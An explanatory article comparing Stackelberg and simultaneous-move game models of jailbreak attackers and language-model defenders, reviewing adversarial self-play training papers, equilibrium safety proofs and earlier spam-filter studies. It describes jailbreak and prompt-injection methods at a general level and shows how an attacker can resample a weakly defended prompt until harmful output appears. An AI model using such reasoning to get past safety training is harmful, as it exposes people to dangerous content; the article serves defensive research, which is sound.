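# Stackelberg and Simultaneous-Move Models of Jailbreak Attackers and Defenders

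## What are the two models of a jailbreak contest?

A jailbreak is a prompt or series of prompts that gets a language model to produce output its developer trained it to withhold. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, lists rewording, fictional role-play and indirection among the usual methods. A typical target is advice on altering a virus so that it spreads more easily.

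In a jailbreak contest, the defender is a language model, together with any filters around it, that should answer legitimate requests and decline harmful ones. The attacker is a person or model that tries to obtain harmful output by writing prompts or retraining the defender's weights. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, offers two standard models of such a contest. In a Stackelberg model, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, the defender commits to its behaviour first, and the attacker studies it and responds. In a simultaneous-move model, each side chooses without seeing the other's choice. The best defender can differ between the two models.

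### Safety training and trained attackers

Developers usually teach a model to decline harmful requests in two stages. First, they train it to imitate demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good replies. Then they use reinforcement learning, in which the model answers malicious prompts, a grader scores the answers, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

Both stages need malicious prompts, and for a long time these came from a fixed collection, written by human testers ("red-teamers") or generated with known jailbreak techniques. According to Wallace and colleagues, such collections are so small that a model soon overfits to the attack patterns in them and stays vulnerable to an opponent who adapts. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Microsoft, makes the same point. The usual remedy has been to attack a finished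 model, patch the holes, and start again. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* that this loop keeps the defender always behind, while attackers become expert at exploiting holes that have already been patched.

So developers began to train attackers as well. Bullwinkel and colleagues trace the idea to 2022 work by Perez and others, which used reinforcement learning to train one language model to attack another, with a toxicity classifier's score as the reward. Much of the later work trained only the attacker and kept the defender fixed, but newer systems update both. Training the attacker matters because, as Bullwinkel and colleagues found, removing a model's safety training does not automatically make it a good attacker.

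Another reason is that human red-teaming is too slow to produce attacks in the volume and variety that training needs, according to *GPT‑Red* (2026), OpenAI's announcement accompanying the paper. OpenAI's trained attacker also found a working attack against GPT-5.1 in 84% of a set of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. Those attacks were prompt injections, which are instructions planted in a web page, file or e-mail that the model reads while doing a task for someone else. Jailbreaks come from the user instead, but the same two game models apply to both.

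### Players, policies and payoffs

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each output for each input. The defender's policy covers every possible prompt, including prompts nobody has written yet. The attacker's policy gives the probability of sending each prompt. In the notation of Liu and colleagues, the attacker draws a prompt $y_A$ from its policy $\pi_A$, and the defender draws a reply $y_D$ from $\pi_D(\cdot \mid y_A)$. A reward model, trained to grade conversations, then gives the pair a score $r(y_A, y_D)$ between −1 and 1. The defender's payoff is the average score:

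$$U_D(\pi_D, \pi_A) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(y_A, y_D)\,]$$

The attacker has its own payoff, $U_A$. A player uses a pure strategy if it picks the same option every time and a mixed strategy if it chooses at random with fixed probabilities. Language models normally sample their replies, so a defender's policy is usually mixed.

Liu and colleagues analyse a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain equals the other's loss, so $U_A = -U_D$. Their training rewards prevent a solution in which the defender refuses everything. The defender gains points when its reply is harmless, and additional points when it correctly decides whether to refuse. The attacker receives the negative of both, so it can win by extracting something harmful or by making an innocent request look harmful so that the defender refuses it. Refusing legitimate requests is called over-refusal.

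A game is general-sum when one side's gain need not equal the other's loss. Wallace and colleagues describe the rewards in the OpenAI system as "typically asymmetric". The attacker is rewarded for a successful breach, and the defender for resisting the attack and completing its task. If the defender ignores the planted instruction but fails at its task, neither side wins, which cannot happen in a zero-sum game. Bullwinkel and colleagues also reward their defender for helpful answers to ordinary requests, where the attacker has nothing at stake. Any developer who cares about usefulness as well as safety is likely to have general-sum payoffs, and most of the differences between the two models arise in games of this kind.

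### The two solution concepts

Both concepts rest on the best response, the choice that gives a player most when the other player's policy is taken as fixed. For the attacker,

$$BR_A(\pi_D) = \arg\max_{\pi_A} U_A(\pi_D, \pi_A)$$

This is a set, since several attacks may do equally well.

The standard solution of a simultaneous-move game is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies $(\pi_D^*, \pi_A^*)$ in which each is a best response to the other:

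$$U_D(\pi_D^*, \pi_A^*) \ge U_D(\pi_D, \pi_A^*) \quad \text{for every } \pi_D$$

$$U_A(\pi_D^*, \pi_A^*) \ge U_A(\pi_D^*, \pi_A) \quad \text{for every } \pi_A$$

In the first line the defender tries out every alternative while the attacker's policy stays where it is.

In the Stackelberg model the attacker's policy moves. The defender is the leader, the player who commits first, and the attacker is the follower. The leader asks what the follower would do against each possible commitment and picks the commitment with the best result:

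$$\max_{\pi_D} \; \max_{\pi_A \in BR_A(\pi_D)} U_D(\pi_D, \pi_A)$$

A bilevel optimisation problem contains a second optimisation problem, which here is the attacker's. Its solution is a Stackelberg equilibrium, which consists of the leader's commitment and the follower's response.

The inner maximum in that formula means that when two attacks are equally good for the attacker, the attacker chooses the one that hurts the defender less. Game theorists call the result a strong Stackelberg equilibrium. The weak version assumes the attacker chooses the more harmful attack, so its formula has a minimum in place of the inner maximum. Jain, Tsai and colleagues (2010), in *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police*, give the usual reasons for preferring the strong version. It always exists, while the weak one may not, and the defender can often bring it about by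 changing its commitment slightly so that the attacker is no longer indifferent.

The two models also make different assumptions about what each player knows. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2011), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, point out that a Stackelberg defender has to know the attacker's payoffs, while the attacker only needs to observe the defender's policy. In the simultaneous game, the attacker observes nothing and has to work out the defender's policy from the defender's payoffs. Korzhyk and colleagues think the assumption that the attacker can do this is much harder to justify in practice.

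### A game in which commitment pays

The small game below, which Korzhyk and colleagues use, shows how much the two solutions can differ. The row player chooses a or b, the column player chooses c or d, and each cell gives the row player's payoff first.

| | c | d |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| b | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Suppose first that the players move simultaneously. The row player gets one point more from a than from b, whether the column player chooses c (1 against 0) or d (3 against 2). This makes b strictly dominated, so the row player will not use it. The column player can work this out, expects a, and chooses c, which gives 1 point instead of the 0 from d. The pair (a, c) is the only Nash equilibrium, and the row player earns 1.

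Now let the row player commit first, to a with probability $p$ and b with probability $1-p$. The column player expects $p$ from c and $1-p$ from d, and so prefers d whenever $p$ is below one half. When the column player chooses d, the row player earns

$$3p + 2(1-p) = 2 + p$$

The leader wants $p$ as large as possible without making the follower switch back to c. Committing to b alone earns the leader 2. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, increases $p$ in steps, with $p = 0.49$ earning 2.49 and $p = 0.499$ earning 2.499, towards a limit of 2.5. At exactly one half the follower is indifferent, and if it breaks the tie in the leader's favour by choosing d, the leader earns 2.5. Beyond one half the follower switches to c and the leader earns at most 1.

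The dominated row is worth playing only because of its effect on the other player, and it has that effect only if the commitment is binding. Conitzer observes that if the row player merely announced b, it would still gain a point by switching to a at the last moment, so the column player would foresee the switch and choose c. The follower must also see the leader's probabilities but not the result of the draw. If the leader tossed a coin and let the follower see which row came up, the leader would earn only 1 after a and 2 after b, so it could never average more than 2.

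### Why a leader does no worse than in a Nash equilibrium

Under favourable tie-breaking the advantage in this game is an instance of a general rule. Take any Nash equilibrium $(\pi_D^*, \pi_A^*)$ of the simultaneous game. The defender, as leader, is free to commit to $\pi_D^*$. The attacker then picks from its best responses to $\pi_D^*$, and $\pi_A^*$ is one of them by the definition of Nash equilibrium. Since the attacker takes whichever of these suits the defender best, the defender gets at least what it got in the equilibrium:

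$$\max_{\pi_D} \; \max_{\pi_A \in BR_A(\pi_D)} U_D(\pi_D, \pi_A) \;\ge\; \max_{\pi_A \in BR_A(\pi_D^*)} U_D(\pi_D^*, \pi_A) \;\ge\; U_D(\pi_D^*, \pi_A^*)$$

The left-hand side is the defender's Stackelberg payoff, so committing cannot cost it anything.

The argument holds only if the leader can commit to a mixed policy, because the equilibrium policy may be mixed. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who must openly commit to rock loses every time. A player who commits to choosing each move at random with equal probability does as well as in the simultaneous game.

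It also depends on the tie-breaking assumption, though less than one might think. Von Stengel and Zamir (2010) dropped the assumption in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* and compared whole sets of possible payoffs. They proved that the leader's payoffs, as a set, are at least as high as the same player's payoffs in the Nash equilibria of the simultaneous game. The same holds for correlated equilibria, in which both players act on signals from a common source.

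Tie-breaking does affect the choice of policy. In *Pure or Unstable*, Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) studied games whose payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution. With probability one, the best commitment in such a game is unique, and it is either pure and stable or mixed and unstable. A commitment is unstable if the follower has another best response that leaves the leader worse off. The half-and-half commitment in the table is unstable because the leader's payoff drops from 2.5 to 0.5 if the indifferent follower picks c instead of d.

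A nearby commitment removes the tie, but the follower may still choose c by mistake. At $p = 0.49$ that mistake lowers the follower's payoff by only 0.02 and the leader's by 2 points. At $p = 0.4$ it lowers the follower's payoff by 0.2, so a careless follower is less likely to make it, and the leader still gets 2.4 against a careful one. For this reason Bulinski and colleagues advise leaders to consider policies that allow for a follower whose response is only nearly optimal. The problem does not arise in zero-sum games, because two responses that give the attacker the same payoff also give the defender the same payoff.

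### From oligopoly to airport patrols

The leader-follower model began in economics. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (2024) credits von Stackelberg with showing that when two firms compete by choosing how much to produce, a firm that can commit to a quantity gains from doing so. For example, if production is free and the price is 1 minus total output, two firms that choose at the same time each produce 1/3 and earn 1/9. If one firm commits first, it produces 1/2, its rival responds by producing only 1/4, and the leader earns 1/8.

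Security researchers adopted the Stackelberg model because terrorists can watch a site before they attack it. Police at Los Angeles International Airport have used a program named ARMOR since August 2007 to randomise road checkpoints and dog patrol routes. Jain and colleagues report that these checkpoints had inspected 285,589 vehicles by January 2009. A sister program, IRIS, which assigns US air marshals to flights, began limited use in October 2009. The police or marshals are the leader in these games, and their randomised schedule is the mixed strategy.

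In an example from Jain and colleagues, an attack gives the defender 5 and the attacker −10 if the target is guarded, and gives the defender −20 and the attacker 30 if it is not. The payoffs do not sum to zero, so the game is general-sum. If guards cover the target with probability $c$, the attacker's expected payoff from attacking it is $30 - 40c$, which is negative when $c$ is above three quarters. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) proposes the same method for AI oversight, with scarce auditors in place of guards.

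The patrol model depends on the assumption that the attacker can observe the defender's strategy, and this assumption can fail. Korzhyk and colleagues mention undercover officers, whom an attacker may have no practical way to observe, and suggest that a simultaneous-move game may then be the better description. They also prove that in a large class of patrol games the defender need not worry about which model is right. Papers on jailbreaks have used both models. *MAGIC* (2026) sets out a sequential game for training and classifies the game of Liu and colleagues as simultaneous. *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (2025) names the defender as leader and the attacker as follower, but its defender commits to one reply at a time, which the attacker reads before writing the next prompt.

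## Who moves first when a prompt reaches a deployed model?

Papers describe jailbreaks as simultaneous, sequential or Stackelberg games, and they often disagree because they order different events. In a conversation, the attacker moves first because the prompt comes before the reply. Over the life of a product, the developer usually moves first by fixing the model's weights before most attackers start work on it. During training, both sides may keep changing, possibly at different rates.

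### The order of updates

*Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) studies a decision-maker who keeps retraining a classifier while the people it classifies keep adapting to it. The paper argues that the player who updates more slowly is the leader, because the faster player has time to settle on a best response between the slower player's updates.

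Zrnic and colleagues use a spam filter as their running example. If the filter stays in place for many months, spammers write e-mails that get past it, so the filter's operator leads. If the operator instead retrains it every couple of hours while spammers change their e-mails once a week, the spammers have to plan for how the filter will adapt to them, so they lead. For logistic regression, a standard type of classifier, they prove that both sides do better when the classifier's operator follows than when it leads.

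These results assume convex losses and that one side adapts much faster than the other. The training loss of a neural network is not convex, so the theorems do not apply directly to language models, but the reasoning is still useful. A developer who retrains a model every few months leads attackers who try new prompts every hour, while one who updates an input filter within hours may be following attackers who reuse one template for weeks.

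### How papers assign the roles

The objective of Liu and colleagues has the attacker's minimisation on the outside and the defender's maximisation on the inside:

$$\min_{\pi_A} \max_{\pi_D} \; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(y_A, y_D)\,]$$

Taken literally, this formula means the attacker fixes a policy first and the defender responds to it, the reverse of a defender-led Stackelberg game. But the safety theorem concerns a Nash equilibrium, in which neither policy comes first, so *MAGIC* calls the game normal-form, its term for a simultaneous game. The players still take turns sending messages, because the defender's policy $\pi_D(\cdot \mid y_A)$ takes the attacker's prompt as input.

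The alternative in *MAGIC* is a sequential game in which the attacker selects a prompt and the defender reads it before replying. The attacker is the Stackelberg leader and again solves the outer optimization problem, taking the defender's best reply to each prompt as given.

Han and Zhu make the defender the leader in *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense*, although it commits only to single replies and not to a policy. Zhu gives the players the opposite roles in *LLM-Stackelberg Games*, also from 2025, and calls the jailbreaking user the "strategic leader" because the user writes the prompt to which the model responds.

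Other papers use the term "Stackelberg" in different ways. *Automatic Dialectic Jailbreak* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls its contest a Stackelberg game but proves convergence to a Pareto–Nash equilibrium, which has no leader. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026), the defender commits to a level of spending on finding and repairing vulnerabilities, rather than to a reply or a set of weights. The attacker then decides how hard to search for vulnerabilities.

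### Speaking first and still being the follower

An attacker who studies a finished model and then writes a prompt is the follower, even though the attacker sends the first message. Research on sequential games defines commitment in terms of a policy, which covers every prompt, rather than a single action, such as a reply to one prompt. In *Computing Stackelberg Equilibrium with Memory in Sequential Games* (2021), the leader commits to a randomised choice at every decision point that could arise, and the follower plays a best response to the whole plan. Under this definition, the leader need not act first once play begins.

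Suppose, for example, that an attacker can ask for a full laboratory protocol or for a general overview of the same subject. The developer, as the defender, would rather answer either request than refuse it, but prefers to receive the request for an overview. Each cell gives the defender's payoff first.

| Attacker's prompt | Defender answers | Defender refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Full protocol | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
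| Overview | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

If the defender decides after reading the prompt, it answers both requests, since answering earns it 1 or 2 and refusing earns it 0. The attacker foresees this and asks for the protocol, and the defender earns 1. If the defender instead commits in advance to refusing protocols and answering overviews, the attacker gets 0 from asking for the protocol and 1 from asking for the overview. It therefore asks for the overview, and the defender earns 2. The attacker sends its prompt before the defender responds in both versions, but in the second the defender can no longer revise its policy when the prompt arrives.

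A deployed model with frozen weights cannot revise its policy after seeing a prompt, so the developer can commit it to refusing even when answering would be slightly better at the time. In the sequential game of *MAGIC*, the defender must choose the best reply to each prompt as it comes, so it cannot commit to refusing in advance.

### A safety guarantee from Nash equilibrium

Liu and colleagues prove that a defender at a Nash equilibrium of their zero-sum game replies safely to every prompt. They assume that an unsafe reply scores −1, that a safe reply scores zero or more, and that a plain refusal scores exactly zero because it is safe but unhelpful. The proof is by contradiction:

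1. Suppose that at the equilibrium $(\pi_D^*, \pi_A^*)$ the defender gives an unsafe reply to some prompt $y^0$.
2. An attacker who always sent $y^0$ would bring the average score down to −1. The equilibrium attacker must do at least as well, so the average score $U_D(\pi_D^*, \pi_A^*)$ is at most −1.
3. A defender that refused everything would score at least zero against any attacker, including $\pi_A^*$.
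4. The defender could therefore gain by switching to blanket refusal. Its policy was not a best response, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium.

The second step works even if the equilibrium attacker never sends $y^0$, because it only requires that the attacker could.

The proof treats the defender as giving one fixed reply to each prompt, whereas language models usually sample their replies. With sampling, the same steps show only that the *average* score on each prompt is at least zero. Suppose a good answer scores 1 and the defender gives an unsafe reply, scoring −1, with probability $q$. The average is

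$$(1-q) - q = 1 - 2q$$

which is zero or more for any $q$ up to one half. A defender that produced harmful output on half its attempts at a given prompt could still satisfy this condition.

Liu and colleagues note that the theorem describes an equilibrium and does not guarantee that training will reach one. Their training also uses extra rewards, which they interpret as constraints on the two policies. One constraint forbids the defender from refusing benign queries. They say that the theorem applies "verbatim" to the constrained game, but the third step of the proof relies on a defender that refuses everything, which this constraint rules out. The proof could instead use a defender that refuses harmful requests and answers benign ones safely, provided the defender can tell the two apart.

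### A guarantee for every sampled reply

*MAGIC* replaces Nash equilibrium with subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each player would also act optimally at every point the game could reach. Here each prompt is such a point. The defender must have an optimal reply ready for all of them, and the attacker picks the prompt that does best against those replies. The theorem assumes that for every prompt the defender has some fallback, such as a refusal, with a score of at least zero. It concludes that every reply the defender might give, and not just the average, scores at least zero. The proof goes as follows:

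1. Take any prompt $y_A$. Because the fallback is available, the defender's best achievable average on this prompt is at least zero.
2. Let $M(y_A)$ be the highest score that any single reply to the prompt can earn. No mixture of replies can average more than $M(y_A)$, and always giving the top reply averages exactly that. So the best average equals $M(y_A)$, which is therefore at least zero.
3. If the defender gave any probability to a reply with a lower score, its average would fall below $M(y_A)$ and it would not be acting optimally. So every reply it might give scores $M(y_A)$.

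This argument doesn't use the attacker's payoff, so it also holds in general-sum games, where the second step of the earlier proof can fail. However, it places a much stronger requirement on the defender, which a real model can only approximate. A language model that samples from its full distribution gives every string, including unsafe ones, a nonzero probability.

Both theorems define safety by the score, so their guarantees depend on how replies are scored. *MAGIC* trains the defender with a reward of 1 for a harmless reply and −1 for a harmful one, plus 0.5 for a correct decision about whether to refuse or −0.5 for a wrong one. Refusing a benign request therefore scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so refusals always score above zero. Harmful content always scores below zero, even in reply to a benign request (−1 + 0.5 = −0.5). If the refusal term were 2, harmful content in reply to a benign request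 would score −1 + 2 = 1 and would count as safe. Increasing that term to reduce over-refusal can therefore break the guarantee. The guarantee also fails if the grader labels a harmful reply as harmless.

### Prompts the attacker never sends

*MAGIC* presents its guarantee as stronger than that of a Nash equilibrium because it covers individual replies, not only averages. If the defender can choose its reply to each prompt separately, the two guarantees differ only on prompts that the equilibrium attacker never sends. When the attacker does send a prompt, a Nash defender never replies unsafely, because any chance of an unsafe reply would lower its average payoff. The defender's reply to an unsent prompt doesn't affect its payoff, so equilibrium requires only that the attacker not gain by switching to that prompt.

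In a simple game, the attacker chooses between two prompts. The first is an openly harmful request, for which the defender's best reply is a refusal, which scores 0. The second is an innocent-looking request, for which a good answer scores 1 and a harmful one −1. Suppose the attacker always sends the first prompt and the defender always refuses it, but the defender would answer the second prompt harmfully 40% of the time and well otherwise. The attacker wants a low score, so it has no reason to switch to the second prompt, which would average 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The defender has no reason to improve its reply to a prompt it never receives. This is a Nash equilibrium, but it is not subgame-perfect, because the defender would not reply optimally if the second prompt arrived.

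The flaw matters after release, when real attackers may want something different from the attacker in the game. The game's attacker loses a point whenever the defender gives a good answer, but someone who only wants the harmful output loses nothing and can resend the second prompt until that output appears. With a 40% chance on each attempt, the probability of at least one success in three attempts is $1 - 0.6^3$, or about 78%.

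To find such flaws in training, something has to send the prompts that an equilibrium attacker would ignore. Majumdar and Chavan work out how long this could take for a finite set of $N$ attacks. They assume that in every round testers have at least a probability $\epsilon$ of finding each unrepaired attack, that the developer repairs whatever they find, and that later updates never undo a repair. The probability that a given attack survives $t$ rounds is then at most $(1-\epsilon)^t$, so the probability that any attack survives is at most

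$$N(1-\epsilon)^t$$

With 10,000 attacks and a 1% chance of finding each one per round, 1,382 rounds are enough to repair them all with 99% probability. An attacker that sends only its most profitable prompts has no chance of finding the others, so the 1% assumption fails for those. The set of attacks may also keep growing, for example as developers allow longer conversations. Majumdar and Chavan show that testing can then eventually deal with each attack, although some attack remains open at any given time.

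### When the order makes no difference to the defender

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, observe that the defender's problem can be independent of the attacker. Suppose the defender is free to choose a separate reply for every prompt, as if filling in a table. Its payoff is then a weighted sum over prompts:

$$U_D(\pi_D, \pi_A) = \sum_{y_A} \pi_A(y_A)\, g(y_A, \pi_D)$$

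Here $g(y_A, \pi_D)$ is the defender's average payoff on the prompt $y_A$, which depends only on how the defender replies to that prompt. The attacker's policy sets the weight on each prompt, but the weights don't affect which reply is best for any one prompt. A defender that gives the best reply to every prompt is therefore playing a best response to every possible attacker, and it would gain nothing from seeing the attacker's policy before choosing its own.

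In a zero-sum game, the defender would gain nothing by moving first. An attacker who sees the defender's policy sends the prompt with the lowest $g$. The best-reply defender already makes $g$ as high as possible on every prompt, so no other commitment can raise that minimum. The Nash, subgame-perfect and Stackelberg models can therefore all use the same defender.

Paulus and colleagues also penalise each player for moving away from a reference model. Because of the penalty, the attacker gives some probability to every prompt that its reference model could produce, so a Nash equilibrium in their game requires the defender to reply optimally to each of those prompts. But the penalty also prevents the defender from ruling out unsafe replies. At the optimum, the probability of a reply is proportional to its reference probability times $e^{R/\beta}$, where $R$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the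 strength of the penalty. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give a safe and an unsafe reply, the safe one earns 1 point more, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The unsafe reply is then about 1/22,000 as likely as the safe one.

The order of play can matter again if any of three conditions fails. The first is that the defender can choose each reply separately. This may fail because a language model uses the same weights for all prompts, and Majumdar and Chavan cite evidence that further fine-tuning can disrupt earlier safety training. Suppose a developer can secure only one of two equally dangerous prompts. The developer would want to secure the one the attacker will send, but an attacker who sees which prompt is secured will send the other. Picking one at random, with equal probability, and keeping the result secret would stop half the attacks.

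A second condition is that the prompt contains everything the defender needs to know. In the derivation by Paulus and colleagues, the optimal reply depends on the original request and on whether it was harmful, but the real defender sees only the attacker's rewritten version and has to infer the rest. The best reply to a prompt can therefore depend on the attacker's policy. For example, answering may be best if 90 benign users and 10 attackers send the same wording, but refusing may be best if attackers adopt that wording and send it 900 times.

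The defender must also gain nothing by influencing which prompts arrive or whether any arrive. This condition fails in the protocol example above, where refusing one request steers the attacker towards another that the defender prefers. It also fails in the investment game of Majumdar and Chavan, where the defender can spend enough on discovery and repair that an attack isn't worth attempting. Such spending is worthwhile only if the attacker takes it into account before deciding whether to attack.

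## What did spam-filter research find when it compared the two models?

Researchers built both models for spam filtering years before anyone applied them to jailbreaks. A spam filter is a classifier trained on past e-mail to separate spam from legitimate mail, and a very small change can get a message past it. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020) added one word common in legitimate mail to each spam message, and the share of spam that a standard filter missed rose from 19% to 50%.

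The field has been traced to a 2004 paper by Dalvi and others, which treated spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary. Nash equilibria of this game were too hard to compute, so Dalvi and colleagues had the players take turns. The designer fits a classifier to unaltered data, the adversary finds the best attack on it, the designer fits a new classifier to that attack, and the cycle repeats. Neither side plans for the other's next reply, much as in the cycle of attacking and patching language models.

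In *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, Brückner and Scheffer (2011) gave the filter and the adversary separate cost functions. Other researchers had made the game zero-sum by assuming that the adversary wants to do the filter as much damage as possible, which Brückner and Scheffer considered too pessimistic for many applications. A fraudster wants to profit from stolen account details, which is not the exact opposite of an e-mail provider's aim of catching spam while blocking almost no legitimate mail.

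### The filter as leader

The defender in this game is a learner, who chooses the filter's weights $w$. The attacker is a data generator, a single player who stands for all senders of e-mail. Each past e-mail is a list of features $x_i$, such as which words it contains, with a label $y_i$ for spam or legitimate. The filter computes a score $w^\top x$ and blocks the message if the score is positive. The generator can replace each $x_i$ with an altered version $x'_i$. If all e-mails count equally, the two costs are

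$$C_L(w, x') = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell_L(w^\top x'_i, y_i) + \frac{\rho_L}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$$

$$C_G(w, x') = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell_G(w^\top x'_i) + \frac{\rho_G}{2n}\sum_i \lVert x'_i - x_i\rVert^2$$

The learner's loss increases with classification errors on the altered e-mails and with large weights, which tend to overfit. The generator's loss increases when its messages get high scores, because the filter blocks those, and with every change it makes. The parameter $\rho_G$ controls how much the changes add to this loss.

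The learner commits first, so its problem is a bilevel program:

$$\min_w \max_{x'} C_L(w, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad x' \in \arg\min_{\tilde{x}} C_G(w, \tilde{x})$$

Programs of this kind are NP-hard even when every function in them is linear. Brückner and Scheffer avoid part of the difficulty by assuming that $\ell_G$ is smooth and convex and that the generator can choose any feature values at all. The generator then has exactly one best response, so ties do not arise, and setting the derivative of its cost to zero gives

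$$x'_i = x_i + \tau_i w, \qquad \tau_i = -\frac{1}{\rho_G}\,\ell'_G(w^\top x'_i)$$

The generator moves every e-mail in the direction that lowers its score fastest, so a single number, $\tau_i$, describes the change to a message that may have hundreds of thousands of features. Substituting the formula for this change into the learner's objective function gives an ordinary optimisation problem that standard software can handle, although it may find only a local optimum.

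A toy example with one spam message and one feature shows why the order of play matters. The feature starts at 1, the learner's cost is $-wx' + w^2/2$, and the spammer's cost is $wx' + (x'-1)^2/2$. The spammer's best response is $x' = 1 - w$.

| How the learner chooses | Weight $w$ | Altered feature $x'$ | Learner's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the spammer | 1 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Nash equilibrium | 1/2 | 1/2 | −0.125 |
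| Stackelberg leader | 1/3 | 2/3 | −0.167 |

In the Nash equilibrium, the learner takes $x'$ as given and sets $w = x'$. The spammer's response is $x' = 1 - w$, so both equal one half. When the learner moves first, it substitutes that response into its own cost, which becomes $-w + \tfrac{3}{2}w^2$ and is lowest at $w = \tfrac{1}{3}$. It relies less on the feature because it takes into account that a heavier weight would give the spammer more reason to change the feature.

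### When neither side sees the other's choice

Brückner and Scheffer had already studied the simultaneous version of this game in *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games* (2009). The mathematician Christian Kanzow later found a flaw in their proof that the equilibrium is unique, and the three published a corrected theorem in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (2012).

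Uniqueness matters because a Nash filter is a best response only to the generator's strategy in the same equilibrium. If there are two equilibria, $(w^*, x^*)$ and $(w^\circ, x^\circ)$, a learner who chooses $w^*$ while the generator chooses $x^\circ$ may suffer an arbitrarily high loss, and neither player can predict this mismatch. A Stackelberg leader avoids this problem because the generator sees which filter the leader chose, and all optimal commitments give the leader the same loss.

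An equilibrium exists if the losses are smooth and convex, the penalties are strongly convex, and each player chooses from a bounded, closed and convex set. For the equilibrium to be unique, Brückner and colleagues also require the two loss functions to have the same curvature and the penalties to be large enough. In their version of logistic regression, with equal weight on every e-mail, the second requirement is satisfied when

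$$\rho_L\,\rho_G \ge 1$$

If $\rho_G$ is 8, the learner's penalty must be at least 1/8. If changes are easier for the spammer and $\rho_G$ is 2, the penalty must be at least 1/2. A learner who expects larger changes therefore has to fit the old data less closely. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. When Brückner and colleagues started their algorithms from random points, every run reached the same equilibrium even with the bound violated by a factor of 4. At factors of 8 and 16, some runs failed to converge or moved toward different equilibria.

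### Which filter was better?

Brückner and Scheffer compared the two kinds of filter on four collections of e-mail, one of them from a commercial e-mail provider. The collections ranged from 75,496 to 169,612 messages. They trained each filter on 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages from the oldest 4,000 in a collection, and tested it on the later mail, divided into 20 consecutive periods. They repeated the training 20 times with different samples. They scored the filters by F-measure, which combines the share of blocked mail that is spam with the share of spam that the filter blocks.

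The baselines were logistic regression and a support vector machine, two standard classifiers that don't account for an adversary. The Stackelberg filter had three versions, each based on a different assumption about the generator's loss. For each pair of filters, the table shows how many of the 80 periods had one filter doing significantly better or worse than the other.

| Filter | Against support vector machine | Against logistic regression | Against Nash filter |
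|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 72 wins, 0 losses | 72 wins, 0 losses | – |
| Stackelberg, logistic loss | 69 wins, 6 losses | 57 wins, 5 losses | 16 wins, 14 losses |
| Stackelberg, linear loss | 54 wins, 6 losses | 48 wins, 6 losses | 17 wins, 33 losses |
| Stackelberg, worst-case loss | 50 wins, 8 losses | 29 wins, 0 losses | 2 wins, 57 losses |

The best Stackelberg filter and the Nash filter performed almost equally well, with no significant difference in 50 of the 80 periods. The choice of loss function mattered much more than the order of play. The worst-case filter did worse than the logistic one 48 times and better only 9 times, which supports the objection that zero-sum models are too pessimistic. But the worst-case loss also breaks the convexity assumption and makes the filter harder to optimise, which may explain some of its deficit.

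These results are weak evidence about the value of commitment, because the test e-mails were archived and their senders could not have reacted to the filters under test. The experiment measured how well each filter handled the way spam happened to change over the years. On the collection covering only about three months, most filters did about equally well.

Brückner and colleagues ran a more controlled test in which they altered the spam themselves. It did not include a Stackelberg filter. They computed the changes that the generator would make in the Nash equilibrium and tested filters on both the original and the altered mail. On the provider's e-mail, ordinary logistic regression scored 0.957 on original mail and 0.912 on altered mail, while the Nash version scored 0.924 and 0.925.

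Preparing for an adversary therefore lowers the filter's score when the adversary does nothing. Over many periods, the Nash filter would have the higher average score only if spammers adapted in more than about 72% of them. On the mailing-list collection, the break-even point was only about 14%, because the ordinary filter scored 0.987 without adaptation and 0.958 with it, while the Nash filter scored 0.984 and 0.976. The altered spam was not the best response to the ordinary filter, so a spammer who could study that filter might have done more damage. That would strengthen the case for preparing.

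Brückner's doctoral thesis, *Prediction Games* (2012), matched the order of play to where a filter operates. A filter on outgoing mail fits the simultaneous model, because senders who guess wrong are likely to lose their accounts before they can react. A filter that a security company releases to customers at regular intervals fits the Stackelberg model. The learner is the follower when a provider receives unlabelled mail overnight and trains on it before users fetch it in the morning.

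For this last case, Brückner gave more weight to old training messages that resembled the new mail. This did not significantly improve results on three of the four collections. He suspected that new spam campaigns, such as those selling drugs instead of watches, had too little in common with any of the old ones.

### What if the learner doesn't know the spammer's costs?

Both kinds of filter depend on knowing the spammer's costs. Rios Insua and colleagues argue that this assumption of common knowledge, which the field has made since Dalvi's paper, is unrealistic in security, where adversaries try to hide information. The spam experiments support their argument. Brückner and colleagues tried to estimate $\rho_G$ from the most recent training messages, but its value barely affected the filter's score on those messages, even though it affected the score on later mail. They eventually fixed it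 at 8 for their logistic filter on all four collections.

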